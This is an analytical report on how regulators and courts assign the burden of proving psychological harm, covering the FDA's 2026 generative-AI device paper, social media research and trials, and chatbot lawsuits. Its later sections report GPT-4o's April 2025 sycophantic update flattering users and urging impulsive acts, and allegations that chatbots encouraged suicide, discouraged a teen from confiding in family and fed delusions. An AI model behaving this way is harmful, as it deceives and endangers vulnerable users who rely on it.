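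Speakers disagreed about how to regulate a product that keeps changing. Diana Zuckerman, head of the nonprofit NCHR, said it was nearly impossible to evaluate such a system, especially for an agency as understaffed as the FDA. She thought 510(k) was the wrong route for these products and wanted randomized trials for products taking either of the other two routes. Michael Abrams of Public Citizen wanted the FDA to examine how a model's behavior might drift before the product is sold. Jacobson thought developers should test continuously while the FDA audited their process. Two speakers from MIT wanted companies to give independent researchers access to the models so the researchers could simulate crises themselves.

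Abrams also raised the concern that a company might cite its FDA authorization as a defense when injured users sued. Requiring proof before sale would then weaken liability, whereas Shavell's model suggests that the two generally work better together.

### The 2026 discussion paper

In August 2026 the FDA published *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, a 30-page discussion paper on all medical devices that use generative AI. The paper sets no policy. According to the FDA's page for it, the paper is not even draft guidance and leaves open whether its ideas would need new legal powers. It does show what kinds of proof the agency is considering, which Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) describes in detail.

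The FDA would rate each function of a device by how independently it acts and how much harm a wrong output could do. Independence ranges from giving neutral information, to recommending an action, to acting under supervision, to acting alone. Advice on treating poison ivy rates low for harm, while advice on whether chest pain needs emergency care rates high, although both are only information. Adding "talk to your doctor" to a recommendation would not lower its rating. Functions for patients may rate higher than those for clinicians, because patients are less able to spot a mistake. The FDA would also look at how whole conversations develop, since a chat that begins with general information can end in specific advice.

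A device's position on the grid would determine how much evidence its maker needs, but the FDA has not said what evidence each position requires. Covington points out that the agency also has not explained how the grid relates to the three existing risk classes.

The evidence would start with benchmarks, which are large sets of automated tests on the finished product. The FDA compares them to the exams doctors take, which cannot cover every patient a doctor will meet. It proposes ten elements in four groups.

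| Group | What the tests cover | Example of a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Safety | Recognizing emergencies, staying within the device's purpose, admitting uncertainty | Reassuring a user who is getting steadily worse |
| Clinical skill | Medical knowledge, gathering information, calculation, communication | Settling on an explanation before asking enough questions |
| Reliability | Consistency, and performance across different groups of people | Giving a different answer when the user rewords the question |
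| Acting on its own | Planning and using tools safely | Taking an irreversible step without asking a human |

Excessive caution also counts as a failure. A chatbot would do badly if it sent every sad user to an emergency room or refused harmless requests. This rule is sensible, because otherwise a company could pass the safety tests with a product that helps nobody. But none of the ten elements measures whether users become dependent over months.

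Makers would then confirm the results in more realistic conditions. The FDA lists five methods, from least to most demanding:

1. Running the device on information from past patients.
2. Running it during real care, with its outputs recorded but kept out of treatment decisions.
3. Having trained actors play patients.
4. Having clinicians judge how it handled real cases.
5. Following patients who use it in a prospective study, which may be a randomized trial.

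The first four methods mostly assess the device's answers. Only the fifth follows people long enough to show whether they get better or worse, so it matters most for psychological harm. The FDA says it might not require a prospective study for every device. A therapy chatbot for depression would presumably rank high enough on the grid to need one, but the paper does not settle that.

### Less proof before sale, more monitoring after

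The FDA also asks whether it should accept more uncertainty about a device before sale if the maker monitors it closely afterward. Doing so would lower the standard of proof for entering the market and add a burden of production that continues as long as the device is sold. The monitoring could include repeating the original benchmarks, checking for gradual changes in performance, and having independent clinicians review a sample of conversations.

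Innolitics had lobbied for this trade since 2024. It argues that a study before sale examines one version of a product in one group, often months before launch, and that a small company may run out of money before the study ends. Monitoring covers the versions people actually use and can reveal failures that nobody predicted. Innolitics' clients would save money under this rule, but the argument has merit for a product that changes so often.

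Whether monitoring can replace a trial depends partly on the harm. Suppose one conversation in 10,000 goes dangerously wrong. A chatbot with a million conversations a week would have about 100 of these, but clinicians who reviewed 1,000 conversations at random would have about a 90% chance of seeing none of them. Reviewers also usually don't see what happened to the user afterward. To detect lasting harm, the maker would have to follow users over time and compare them with similar people who did not use the chatbot.

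Unlike supplement makers at the time of the ephedra ban, device makers must report certain adverse events to the FDA. This requirement helps only if the maker hears about the event and connects it with the device. Reporting is voluntary for patients and individual doctors, and a patient who slowly withdraws from friends may never report anything.

The FDA would also have to decide what happens when the monitoring results are ambiguous. Ambiguous results would favor the maker if the FDA had to justify each new restriction, as European regulators did with rimonabant. The trade would be much safer if the maker had to keep showing good results to stay on the market, because ambiguous results would then count against it. The American Psychiatric Association and others at the 2025 meeting wanted strong monitoring, but Abrams warned that the FDA too often approves first and evaluates problems later.

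The FDA already makes a version of this trade in a pilot program called TEMPO. It exempts participating companies from authorization before sale while they collect data on patients. One participant, Limbic, provides cognitive behavioral therapy through phone calls with an AI voice agent. According to Innolitics, by late August 2026 this therapy was available to people with depression on Medicare, the public insurance program mainly for older Americans. Patients can therefore receive therapy from generative AI under the FDA's supervision before the agency has authorized any such product.

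Groups representing doctors and hospitals want developers to be responsible for how these devices perform. They argue that a tool's maker is best equipped to evaluate it, as Vaidya (2026) reports in *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices*. This argument fits the case for putting the burden of production on whoever can investigate most easily. Hospitals may be able to check how a tool works locally, but they usually cannot inspect or retrain the model.

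### Why ordinary chatbots fall outside

These requirements apply only to medical devices, and whether software is a device depends largely on what its maker intends it for. The law covers products intended to diagnose, treat, cure, mitigate or prevent a disease, and excludes software that encourages a healthy lifestyle and has no connection with disease. A chatbot offered as a treatment for depression would therefore need authorization, while one offered for conversation or general advice would not, even if depressed people used both in the same way.

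A disclaimer does not necessarily keep a product from being regulated as a medical device, because the FDA can infer a maker's intent from its statements, the product's design and how the product is distributed. A company that built a chatbot to deliver depression therapy could not count on avoiding regulation by calling it a friend. This test is harder to apply to a general-purpose chatbot, which has thousands of other uses. MedTech Dive reported in September 2026 that commercial chatbots remained outside the FDA's remit.

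The FDA also does not currently enforce its rules for some software that may legally be a device, such as an app that offers diagnosed psychiatric patients a coping "skill of the day," because it considers the risk low. It has loosened some limits on which digital tools count as wellness products. This leniency is reasonable for a list of breathing exercises, which does the same thing for every user, but a chatbot that begins with breathing exercises can be discussing suicide an hour later.

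Developers and critics disagreed over this boundary at the 2025 meeting. Thomas Hull of Slingshot AI presented Ash, a consumer app for stress and relationship problems. He said the app repeatedly tells users that it cannot diagnose them and that they should pair it with professional care. He argued that existing rules for low-risk products were enough. Zuckerman replied that wellness and mental health overlap and that a vulnerable user can move quickly from a mild problem to a crisis. She also doubted that people who avoid therapy would heed warnings. Zuckerman seems right that a product's risk depends on how people use it as well as on its label, but treating every chatbot that comforts someone as a medical device would block a lot of harmless help.

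The boundary gives companies a reason to avoid making medical claims and gathering evidence to support them. A company that wants to say its chatbot treats depression must pay for trials and wait for a decision, while a competitor that makes no such claim can sell to the same people immediately. Andy Molnar, who has worked in digital health policy, told the advisers that confusion with unregulated wellness apps was holding back digital treatments of proven value. The head of Kintsugi, which was developing software to detect depression from a person's voice, complained of long reviews and uncertain payment from insurers. New chemicals face a similar disadvantage when older competitors are exempt from the same rules.

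Authorization has commercial value because insurers tend to favor FDA-cleared prescription software and do not yet cover standalone chatbots. But a company that charges users a small subscription, or nothing, can operate without insurers' payments.

According to Moen's *Is AI therapy FDA-approved?* (2026), none of the 1,614 AI devices on the FDA's list at the end of September 2026 was a generative AI product for a mental health condition. A government spokesperson told MedTech Dive that the FDA had not authorized a generative AI device for any purpose. Innolitics points to one apparent exception, a clinician-supervised product from UpDoc that the FDA cleared in December 2025. It uses a language model to talk with patients but follows fixed rules underneath, which may be why the government does not count it.

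RAPS's *GenAI* reported that the discussion paper drew more than 500 comments, with widely differing advice. The FDA's device center also plans guidance on clinical evidence for digital mental health devices. Covington expects that a formal policy on generative AI could take months or years. The FDA published its first discussion paper on AI devices in 2019 and an action plan in 2021, and the main guidance followed years later.

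## Social media, where the accusers had to prove harm

Social media reached the public without the evidence required of a medical device. Facebook opened at Harvard in 2004 and Instagram launched in 2010, and no American regulator reviewed either for its effect on mental health. Anyone who suspected harm had to prove it while the platforms kept growing. No American jury decided whether a platform's design had addicted a user until 2026. Among products whose main suspected harm is psychological, social media has the longest record under a rule that makes accusers prove harm.

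### What outsiders could measure

Researchers outside the companies could rarely see what people did on the platforms, so they relied on lucky timing, paid volunteers and surveys.

Facebook first expanded to American colleges one group at a time, which happened to make a useful comparison possible. *Social Media and Mental Health* (Braghieri, Levy and Makarin, 2022) compares how students' mental health changed after Facebook arrived at their college with how it changed over the same period at colleges still without it. Whole campuses gained access at once, so the result does not depend on which students chose to join, though it does assume that the two groups of colleges would otherwise have followed the same trend. Mental health worsened where Facebook arrived, apparently because students compared themselves unfavorably with others. Depression rose by about 7% and anxiety by about 20%, according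 to The Times of Israel's *Facebook directly linked to decline in mental health, new study says*. But *thefacebook and mental health trends* (2023), a post on a statistics blog, points out that early Facebook had no feed of content and no general photo sharing.

Other researchers paid people to quit social media. For *The Welfare Effects of Social Media* (2020), the economist Hunt Allcott and colleagues gave randomly chosen Facebook users $102 each to deactivate their accounts for the four weeks before the 2018 midterm elections. Those who quit spent more time with family and friends, watched more television alone and knew less about the news. *The effects of Facebook and Instagram on the 2020 election* (2024) describes a much larger experiment in 2020, with 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users. Some quit for six weeks and the others for only the first week. Allcott, Stroud and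 Tucker (2025) reported the effect on an index of happiness, depression and anxiety.

The table gives the average effects in standard deviations, a measure of how widely people differ. An improvement of 0.1 would move someone in the middle of the range past about 4% of other people.

| Study | Comparison | Average effect |
|---|---|---|
| Braghieri and colleagues | Colleges with Facebook and colleges without it | 0.085 worse with Facebook |
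| 2018 experiment | Four weeks off Facebook and normal use | 0.09 better off Facebook |
| 2020 experiment, Facebook | Six weeks off and one week off | 0.060 better with six weeks off |
| 2020 experiment, Instagram | Six weeks off and one week off | 0.041 better with six weeks off |

All four results point to a small average harm. In the 2020 experiment, people over 35 seemed to account for the Facebook effect and women under 25 for the Instagram effect. That analysis was exploratory, so the pattern may be partly chance. None of these studies covered children.

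Most research on teenagers relies on surveys. In *The Association Between Adolescent Well-Being and Digital Technology Use* (2019), the psychologists Amy Orben and Andrew Przybylski analyzed three surveys covering 355,358 adolescents in the United States and Britain. Researchers can define technology use and well-being in many defensible ways and pick the combination that gives the answer they want. Orben and Przybylski therefore ran thousands of combinations and examined all the results. Technology use explained at most 0.4% of the variation in well-being, and regularly eating potatoes had nearly as strong a negative association with well-being.

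In *Underestimating Digital Media Harm* (2020), Jean Twenge, Jonathan Haidt and colleagues objected that the analysis combined social media with television and other screen time, which could hide a harm concentrated among girls who use social media heavily. In 2022 Twenge, Haidt and colleagues ran a similar analysis of social media and girls' mental health, and found correlations typically between 0.11 and 0.24, where 1 is a perfect correlation. Orben and Przybylski's 0.4% corresponds to about 0.06 on that scale. Twenge and Haidt are right that an average including television reveals little about Instagram. But their stronger correlations cannot show whether social media makes girls depressed or depressed girls spend more time on it.

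### Why experts still disagreed

After some fifteen years of research, experts still disagreed about how much social media affected adolescents. This was partly because nobody had randomly assigned thousands of teenagers to spend a year or more without it, preferably together with their friends, which would have settled the question. A teenager who quits alone may feel left out, so an experiment on individuals could miss the benefit of a whole school quitting. Surveys usually relied on teenagers' own guesses about their hours online. The platforms also kept changing, so a good study of Facebook in 2005 was weak evidence about TikTok in 2020.

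Researchers also disagreed about whether a small average effect matters. Suppose social media lowered everyone's mood by 0.06 standard deviations in a population where the worst-off 10% count as depressed. The depressed share would rise to about 11%, or roughly one extra case for every 90 people. The effect on a typical person would be tiny, but there would be many extra cases if nearly every teenager used social media. The increase is also far below the doubling of risk that a plaintiff relying on statistics alone would need to show.

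### What the companies knew

The platforms recorded in detail what users watched and for how long, and could test a feature by giving it to a random sample of users. Outsiders generally needed a company's consent to use such data. The 2020 experiment was a collaboration with Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram. *The effects of Facebook and Instagram on the 2020 election* describes the access as "unprecedented."

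Meta also did its own research, some of which became public in 2021 when The Wall Street Journal reported on internal documents that former employee Frances Haugen had leaked. In one presentation, Meta's researchers wrote that 32% of teenage girls said Instagram made them feel worse when they already felt bad about their bodies. Meta replied that for most of the problems in the survey, more of the girls who had the problem said Instagram helped than said it hurt. Both findings rest on users' opinions about what caused their feelings, which is weaker evidence than an experiment.

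People who later sued Meta and obtained its records alleged that it had also run an experiment, in which users who left Facebook for a week reported less depression, anxiety and loneliness, and that it stopped the project without publishing the results. Meta said it stopped because the method was flawed. Participants knew they had quit and may have expected to feel better, but this is also true of the published experiments.

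Meta's experience fits Sachs's argument that a company may be safer not investigating. Meta did not have to study these effects, and when it did, the findings were used against it. *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial* (Ortutay, 2026) describes how the states' later lawsuit grew out of an investigation that followed the press reports.

### The Surgeon General's advisory

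In May 2023 the US Surgeon General, Vivek Murthy, issued an advisory on social media and young people's mental health. Up to 95% of Americans aged 13 to 17 were using social media. Murthy acknowledged that it benefited some of them, but wrote that there was not yet "enough evidence to determine if social media is sufficiently safe" for children and adolescents. He pointed out that the country often puts safety first for toys and medicines, and called for a similar approach to social media.

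Until then, most of the debate had been about whether anyone had proved social media harmful. Because the evidence was disputed, the platforms could carry on as before. Murthy asked instead whether anyone had proved it safe. Nobody had, and on this view the lack of evidence for safety counted against the companies.

The advisory had no legal force and did not define "sufficiently" safe. No company could show that a product with tens of millions of teenage users harms none of them, so a test that weighs benefits against harms, like the FDA's for drugs, would be more workable.

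### The Los Angeles trial

Kaley, identified in court papers as K.G.M., was the plaintiff in the first trial and was 20 when she testified in February 2026. She had started using YouTube at age 6 and Instagram at 9, according to PBS News' *Instagram and YouTube found liable in landmark social media addiction trial*. She sued Meta, YouTube's owner Google, TikTok and Snap for negligence and failing to warn users. TikTok and Snap settled before the trial.

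A federal law known as Section 230 generally protects platforms from liability for what their users post. Judge Carolyn Kuhl therefore limited the case to harm from the platforms' design, such as Instagram's endless scrolling and YouTube's autoplay. This made causation harder to prove, because users experience these features and the posts together. The companies argued that no expert could separate a feature's effect from that of the posts it delivered.

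The defendants asked Judge Kuhl to exclude all eleven of the plaintiffs' experts on causation. She let ten testify, although many of the studies they relied on were correlational, as *Judge Permits 10 Plaintiffs Experts to Testify in Social Media Addiction Cases* (2025) reported. In the Los Angeles Superior Court's *Social Media Cases* (2025), she explained that a judge should keep out unsound reasoning but should not settle scientific disputes. She relied on an earlier California ruling about diesel exhaust and cancer, which held that an expert may draw a reasonable conclusion from inconclusive data. The court in that case also warned against turning away the first victims of a new hazard just because the research is unfinished. Kuhl contrasted that ruling with a case in which the courts had rejected an expert whose claim about a diabetes drug rested on one trial result that might have been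 due to chance.

The companies next argued that Kaley had too little evidence of causation to go before a jury. Kuhl disagreed in a November order (Los Angeles Superior Court, 2025). Kaley had testified that endless scrolling and autoplay harmed her, and a psychiatric expert, Kara Bagot, thought such features could cause this kind of harm. On the claim about warnings, Kaley's mother said she would never have given her daughter a phone if she had known of the dangers. This evidence met Kaley's burden of production, but she still had to persuade the jury.

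The Los Angeles Superior Court's *Verdict Form* (2026) required the jury to decide whether each company's negligence was "a substantial factor in causing harm" to Kaley. The Judicial Council of California's *CACI No. 430. Causation* (2025) gives the state's standard definition: a substantial factor must be more than remote or trivial but need not be the only cause. A company can therefore be liable even if something else, such as trouble at home, also contributed. But its conduct is generally not a substantial factor if the same harm would have happened without it, so jurors still had to imagine Kaley's life without these features.

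Defense lawyers told jurors to ask whether the features were the "driving cause" of her problems, according to Daily Journal's *Closing arguments focus on whether social media features caused teen's harm*. That sounds like a stricter test than the one on the form.

On March 25, 2026, the jury found both companies liable. Good Morning America (2026) reported that ten jurors sided with Kaley on every question and two sided with the companies. Ten votes are enough in a California civil case. The jury awarded $3 million in compensation, with Meta responsible for 70% and YouTube for 30%. It also found malice, oppression or fraud by "clear and convincing evidence", a higher standard of proof than liability required, and added $3 million in punitive damages.

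The verdict shows that a plaintiff can prove psychological harm without statistics showing a doubled risk, if she has a detailed personal history and an expert whose reasoning a judge will admit. It does not establish how often social media harms teenagers. Kuhl refused a new trial in June, finding the evidence "sufficient to support" the verdict. A judge can find this without agreeing with the jury. Both companies appealed in July, according to ABC News' *YouTube joins Meta in appealing jury verdict over users' social media addiction* (2026).

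The second trial involved two teenagers who blamed social media for depression, anxiety and eating disorders. Law360's *Meta Settles With Mental Harm Plaintiff On Eve Of LA Trial* reported that Meta settled during jury selection, and Reuters' *Snap settles with two teens during trial* (2026) reported that Snap settled on November 2. Thousands of similar lawsuits were pending in August, but only one Los Angeles jury had ruled on causation by the time Snap settled.

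### New Mexico and the other states

A New Mexico jury ruled against Meta the day before the Los Angeles verdict. The state sued under its consumer protection law, so it did not have to prove what made a particular child ill. It mainly argued that Meta had misrepresented how safe its platforms were, and state investigators had gone undercover to show that child predators used them. The jury ordered Meta to pay $375 million for misrepresenting safety and for exposing young users to sexual exploitation and mental health harm, according to MediaPost's *Meta Found Liable For Violating New Mexico Consumer Protection Law* (2026). Law360's *Meta Owes Another $567M To Address Harm To NM Kids* reported that a judge added $567 million in August and ordered measures to protect young users.

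That same month, 29 other states took Meta to trial in federal court in California. They too accused it of deceiving the public, as well as designing features to addict children and collecting young children's data without parental consent. The states formally had the burden of persuasion, but the public had largely made up its mind. During jury selection, no prospective juror would call Facebook or Instagram safe for children, according to Law360's *Jury Picked For Meta Social Media Addiction Trial*.

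About a week into the trial, Meta agreed to pay $17 billion, roughly a month of its 2025 revenue, to settle the claims of 47 states. It also agreed to cap children's daily use, stop notifications during school hours, check ages more carefully and limit "like" counts. AP's *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial* (2026) reports that some of these reforms depend on TikTok and YouTube taking similar steps. The payment does not prove that Meta's platforms made children ill, because a company may settle to avoid the cost and publicity of a trial.

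### The case against acting sooner

Defenders of the platforms argue that earlier restrictions would have deprived users of substantial benefits. In Allcott's 2018 experiment, the typical user wanted about $100 to give up Facebook for four weeks. Isolated teenagers, including gay and transgender ones, may find support online that they cannot get at home. If the average harm is as small as the experiments suggest, a ban could easily have been a false refusal.

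A second objection concerns free speech. *Why the Feel Good K.G.M. Social Media Verdict Is Troubling*, from the free-market think tank AEI, argues that Kaley's lawyers got around both Section 230 and the First Amendment by treating a service that carries speech as a defective product. Design and speech are indeed hard to separate, because a recommendation feed keeps people watching but also reflects choices about which speech to show them.

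Past alarms about media are another reason for caution. In the 1950s the psychiatrist Fredric Wertham blamed comic books for juvenile delinquency, and publishers responded by adopting a strict code that shaped comics for decades. The historian Carol Tilley later found that Wertham had manipulated some of his evidence. In *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011), the US Supreme Court struck down a California ban on selling violent video games to minors. The state's studies showed at most a correlation with small effects, and the Court held that "ambiguous proof will not suffice" because the state bore the risk of uncertainty. When a law restricts speech because of its content, the Constitution can put the burden of persuasion on the government, even if the legislature would prefer to place it elsewhere.

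These precedents justify some skepticism, but they are not evidence that Instagram is harmless. Randomized experiments have found a small harm from social media, and Instagram, unlike a comic book, adjusts what it shows to hold each user's attention. The objections are also much stronger against a ban than against measures like those in Meta's settlement. Without removing any posts, Meta could have tested school-hour limits on notifications years earlier with a random sample of teenagers.

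## ChatGPT and Character.AI, released before proof

The startup Character Technologies opened its companion app, Character.AI, in September 2022, and OpenAI released ChatGPT that November. Neither company had to show anyone that long conversations with its product were safe for users' mental health, just as social media companies had not had to prove their platforms safe. Character Technologies and OpenAI each decided what to test before a release and what result was good enough.

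### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

GPT-4o was ChatGPT's default model from May 2024 to August 2025. By the spring of 2025, OpenAI had made five major updates to its personality and helpfulness without changing the model's name. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how one of these updates went wrong.

In training, OpenAI uses several reward signals to score a model's answers on things like correctness, safety and whether users like them. For this update, it added a signal based on ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons, made changes to memory and used fresher data. Each change looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

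The update then went through OpenAI's usual checks.

| Check | What it covered | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Automated tests | Math, coding, chat, personality and general usefulness | Generally good |
| Hands-on testing by staff experts | Whether the answers seem helpful and respectful | Some testers said the behavior "felt" slightly off |
| Safety tests | Mostly harm by malicious users, plus questions on topics like suicide and health | Did not stop the launch |
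| Trial with a small number of users | Ratings, preferences and usage | Users seemed to like it |

None of these checks measured sycophancy. OpenAI had researchers working on emotional reliance, but their work was not yet part of the release process. The company decided to launch because its metrics were good, despite the unease of a few testers.

The update started to reach users on Thursday, April 24, and reached everyone on Friday. It flattered people, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday OpenAI could see something was wrong, and that night it changed the model's standing instructions. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. The update was therefore fully live for about three days, and some users had it for about five. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a shorter account that OpenAI published first, says ChatGPT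 had 500 million weekly users at the time. It admits that sycophantic conversations can cause distress and blames too much attention to short-term feedback. Neither account estimates how many people the update harmed, so the episode is better evidence of a weak release process than of psychological harm.

OpenAI could compare two versions on real users before launch, which researchers studying social media could rarely do, but its trial measured whether users liked the new version. Users' approval is poor evidence of safety when the product may be flattering them. A larger trial with the same measures would probably have made OpenAI more confident in the same wrong conclusion.

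OpenAI promised to add tests for sycophancy, let some users try updates early, and announce even subtle changes along with their known limitations. It also said it would block a launch over problems such as deception or a bad personality, even if the only evidence was testers' judgment. That would put more of the burden of persuasion on whoever at the company wants to launch. But OpenAI wrote this rule, applies it and can drop it. Former OpenAI safety researcher Steven Adler pointed out to Fortune (2025) that the company had already published a rule against sycophancy in its Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave, but OpenAI had no test to enforce that rule.

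### Taking away a model people were attached to

On August 7, 2025, OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 and removed most users' access to the old model. Thousands protested, many under the hashtag #keep4o, and within days OpenAI restored GPT-4o for paying users. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) recounts that one student told OpenAI's chief executive that GPT-5 was "wearing the skin of my dead friend." *The GPT-4o Shock* (2025) quotes a Japanese user who reported crying all morning.

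Lai's study covers 1,482 English-language posts from nine days that August. About 27% expressed a personal attachment to GPT-4o, and about 13% described depending on it for work or other practical tasks. The posts came from only 381 accounts, and people may exaggerate grief in a public protest. Wu (2026) collected 61,846 posts through March 2026 for *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* and found that users also objected to how OpenAI changed the model while it was still available. In September 2025 the company confirmed that it might switch a sensitive or emotional conversation to another model partway through, regardless of which model the user had chosen.

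OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT on February 13, 2026, after about two weeks' notice. OpenAI (2026) said that only 0.1% of users still chose it each day, which is several hundred thousand people out of several hundred million.

Withdrawing a chatbot can therefore hurt people, but the protests do not show whether withdrawing GPT-4o was a false refusal. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) reports that users called the model a companion and a substitute for a therapist, and cites a researcher who saw the attachment itself as a safety concern. Someone who cries over a software update may have lost a real source of comfort or become dependent on the chatbot, quite possibly both. Nobody followed these users to find out whether they recovered in a week or were still unwell months later. The protests do support checking a chatbot early, because withdrawing it does more harm once people have grown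 attached. Regulators similarly found chemicals easier to restrict before factories and customers relied on them.

### Garcia v. Character Technologies

Noam Shazeer and Daniel de Freitas left Google and founded Character Technologies in 2021. Users of their app talk with characters, often modeled on celebrities or fictional figures, or create their own. Investors valued the company at more than $1 billion in March 2023, when it had no revenue, according to Harrison Dupré (2026), in *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy*. The founders returned to Google in 2024 as part of a $2.7 billion deal.

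Weeks later, Megan Garcia of Florida sued the company, both founders and Google. Her son Sewell Setzer III had started using the app in April 2023, soon after turning 14, and died by suicide in February 2024. Garcia alleged that he became addicted to the app and fell in love with a chatbot based on a *Game of Thrones* character, that his mental health declined severely, and that the chatbot's replies encouraged him to die.

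The defendants asked federal judge Anne Conway to dismiss the case. A judge deciding such a request assumes that the plaintiff's allegations are true and asks whether they would amount to a valid claim. When Conway let most of the case continue in May 2025, she therefore did not decide whether the chatbot had caused Sewell's death.

According to Morrison Foerster's *Software Gains New Status as a Product Under Strict Liability Law*, Character Technologies argued that strict product liability did not apply because its app was software rather than a physical good. Courts also generally don't treat ideas or words as products. Conway held that the app was a product as far as Garcia's claims concerned design defects, such as the lack of age checks, but not as far as they concerned the ideas it expressed. Law360's *Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide* quotes her reasoning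 that the harmful conversations "were only possible because of the alleged design defects."

The company also argued that its users had a First Amendment right to receive the chatbot's words. Conway allowed it to raise that right, but said she was not prepared to hold "at this stage" that the output was speech. She let Garcia pursue Google as the maker of a component, because Garcia alleged that the underlying model originated there. She dismissed a claim that the defendants had intentionally inflicted emotional distress.

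The legal scholar Eric Goldman called the ruling dangerous for the whole AI industry. His *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed* argues that strings of words are obviously speech, and that an app's defects can't be separated from its ideas because nobody can discuss the defects without discussing what the app does. The distinction does look weaker for chatbots than for social media. Kaley's lawyers could blame Instagram's endless scrolling rather than the posts, but the danger of a sycophantic chatbot is mostly in what it writes. Age checks and alerts for suicidal users are easier to treat as design. Even if an appeals court agreed that the output is speech, companies could still be liable for some of it, as they already are for fraud.

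Character Technologies agreed to settle Garcia's case before an appeals court could rule or a jury could hear the evidence on what caused Sewell's death. It was one of five cases the company agreed to settle in January 2026, according to Egypt Independent's *Character.ai files for bankruptcy following lawsuits alleging ties to teen suicides* (2026), a reprinted CNN report. Kentucky sued the company and its founders the same month, alleging that they had marketed a dangerous product as harmless entertainment (Kentucky Attorney General, 2026).

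### The lawsuits against OpenAI

Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI in a San Francisco court in August 2025. Their son Adam, who had started using ChatGPT for schoolwork, died by suicide in April 2025, aged 16. The Raines allege that GPT-4o became his closest confidant, discouraged him from telling his family how he felt, gave him information about methods and offered to help him write a suicide note. They also allege that OpenAI's systems flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm without ending a conversation, and that the company rushed its safety testing of GPT-4o to launch ahead of Google.

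In its formal answer that November, OpenAI denied that ChatGPT caused Adam's death. It said that he had had suicidal thoughts for years before using the product, that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had broken its terms of use by getting around the safeguards. It also said he had told ChatGPT about raising his dose of a medication that carries a boxed warning about suicidal thoughts in young people. Both OpenAI's answer and the family's account of the conversations in the complaint are claims made by parties to the lawsuit.

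Adam died on April 11, two weeks before the sycophantic update, so the update did not contribute to his death. When OpenAI withdrew it, the company probably restored the version he had been using.

Seven more suits followed on November 6, 2025, all about GPT-4o. Four concerned people who had died by suicide. Living plaintiffs brought the other three, alleging that ChatGPT had drawn them into delusions. One of them, Allan Brooks, a Canadian who says he had no history of mental illness, had become convinced that he had made a world-changing mathematical discovery. The plaintiffs alleged that OpenAI had released GPT-4o despite internal warnings that it was sycophantic and manipulative. OpenAI called the situation "incredibly heartbreaking." It said it was reviewing the claims and that it trains ChatGPT to recognize distress and guide people toward real-world support.

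State governments also sued OpenAI in 2026, with Florida filing in June and eight other state attorneys general on October 14, according to Tech Policy Press's *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026). They allege that OpenAI presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not, and that the chatbot encouraged delusions and assisted or failed to discourage suicide. OpenAI replied that it has "industry-leading age-specific protections" and wants to work with the states. A claim that a company misdescribed its product, like the one New Mexico won against Meta, may be easier to prove than a family's claim.

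### What a plaintiff has to prove

A family can sue for negligence or, under strict liability, for a defective design, which usually requires showing that the design was unreasonably dangerous. Either way, the family also has to prove that an injury occurred and that the chatbot caused it.

California, where the Raines sued, has already shifted part of this burden to manufacturers. In *Barker v. Lull Engineering* (1978), a case about a construction loader, the state's supreme court held that once a plaintiff shows a product's design caused the injury, the manufacturer may have to prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks. If a court treated ChatGPT as a product and the evidence on its benefits and risks were evenly balanced, OpenAI would lose on that question. But the burden shifts only after the plaintiff has shown causation, so causation is likely to decide many of these cases.

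Suicide makes causation especially hard to prove. Courts have traditionally treated it as the person's own deliberate act, which breaks the causal chain between an earlier wrong and the death. They make exceptions, for example if the defendant caused a mental state in which the person could not resist the impulse. Some courts also ask whether the defendant could have foreseen the suicide. A company that trains its chatbot to recognize suicidal messages will find it hard to argue that it could not have foreseen any suicides.

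American law generally holds people responsible for injuring someone who was already vulnerable, so earlier illness does not excuse a defendant. But the family still has to show that the chatbot made a difference, and Adam's history lets OpenAI argue that he might have died anyway. ChatGPT's 100 suggestions that he seek help support OpenAI's claim that it tried to protect him, but they also suggest that OpenAI's systems detected the danger many times and let the conversations continue.

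Chat logs could make causation easier to prove than it was for Kaley. A jury can read what a chatbot wrote on the night someone died. If the chatbot told a boy not to confide in his mother and he then didn't, that is fairly specific evidence of causation. A log full of talk about suicide is weaker evidence, because someone who was already suicidal would probably produce one too.

A family may find the conversations on a phone, as the Raines did, but the company holds most of the other evidence:

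- It knows which version of the model and which standing instructions were running on a given date. OpenAI did not announce the April 2025 update in advance, and its release notes said too little about what had changed.
- It has the results of its safety tests and any warnings from staff.
- It has the automatic flags on a user's messages, and can see what its systems did in response.
- It can compare millions of users. OpenAI could have checked whether signs of suicidal thinking became more common during the days of the sycophantic update, and it has published estimates of how many users show such signs.

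Outsiders cannot easily recreate this evidence. Wu notes that the latest fixed copy of GPT-4o available to software developers dates from November 2024, and that OpenAI removed access to the later ChatGPT version in February 2026. A plaintiff's expert would probably need OpenAI's cooperation or a court order to test the version Adam was using in April 2025. A plaintiff can usually demand such evidence only after the case survives a motion to dismiss, and a settlement may keep the evidence private. An EU law instead lets courts presume causation in some difficult cases.

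### Safeguards after the lawsuits

Both companies added safeguards, most of them after families had sued.

| Safeguard | Date | Time since the chatbot's release |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI promises to test updates for sycophancy | May 2025 | 2 years 5 months |
| OpenAI confirms it is moving some sensitive chats to other models | September 2025 | 2 years 10 months |
| OpenAI adds parental controls | September 2025 | 2 years 10 months |
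| Character.AI announces an end to open-ended chat for under-18s | October 2025 | 3 years 1 month |
| OpenAI introduces software that estimates whether a user is under 18 | January 2026 | 3 years 2 months |

OpenAI added parental controls about a month after the Raines sued. Character.AI had earlier added pop-ups pointing users to mental health resources, but it didn't stop minors from chatting freely with its characters until a year after Garcia's suit and 20 months after Sewell's death. That is slow for a company that could change its product overnight, but much faster than in social media, where the first verdict on addiction took well over a decade.

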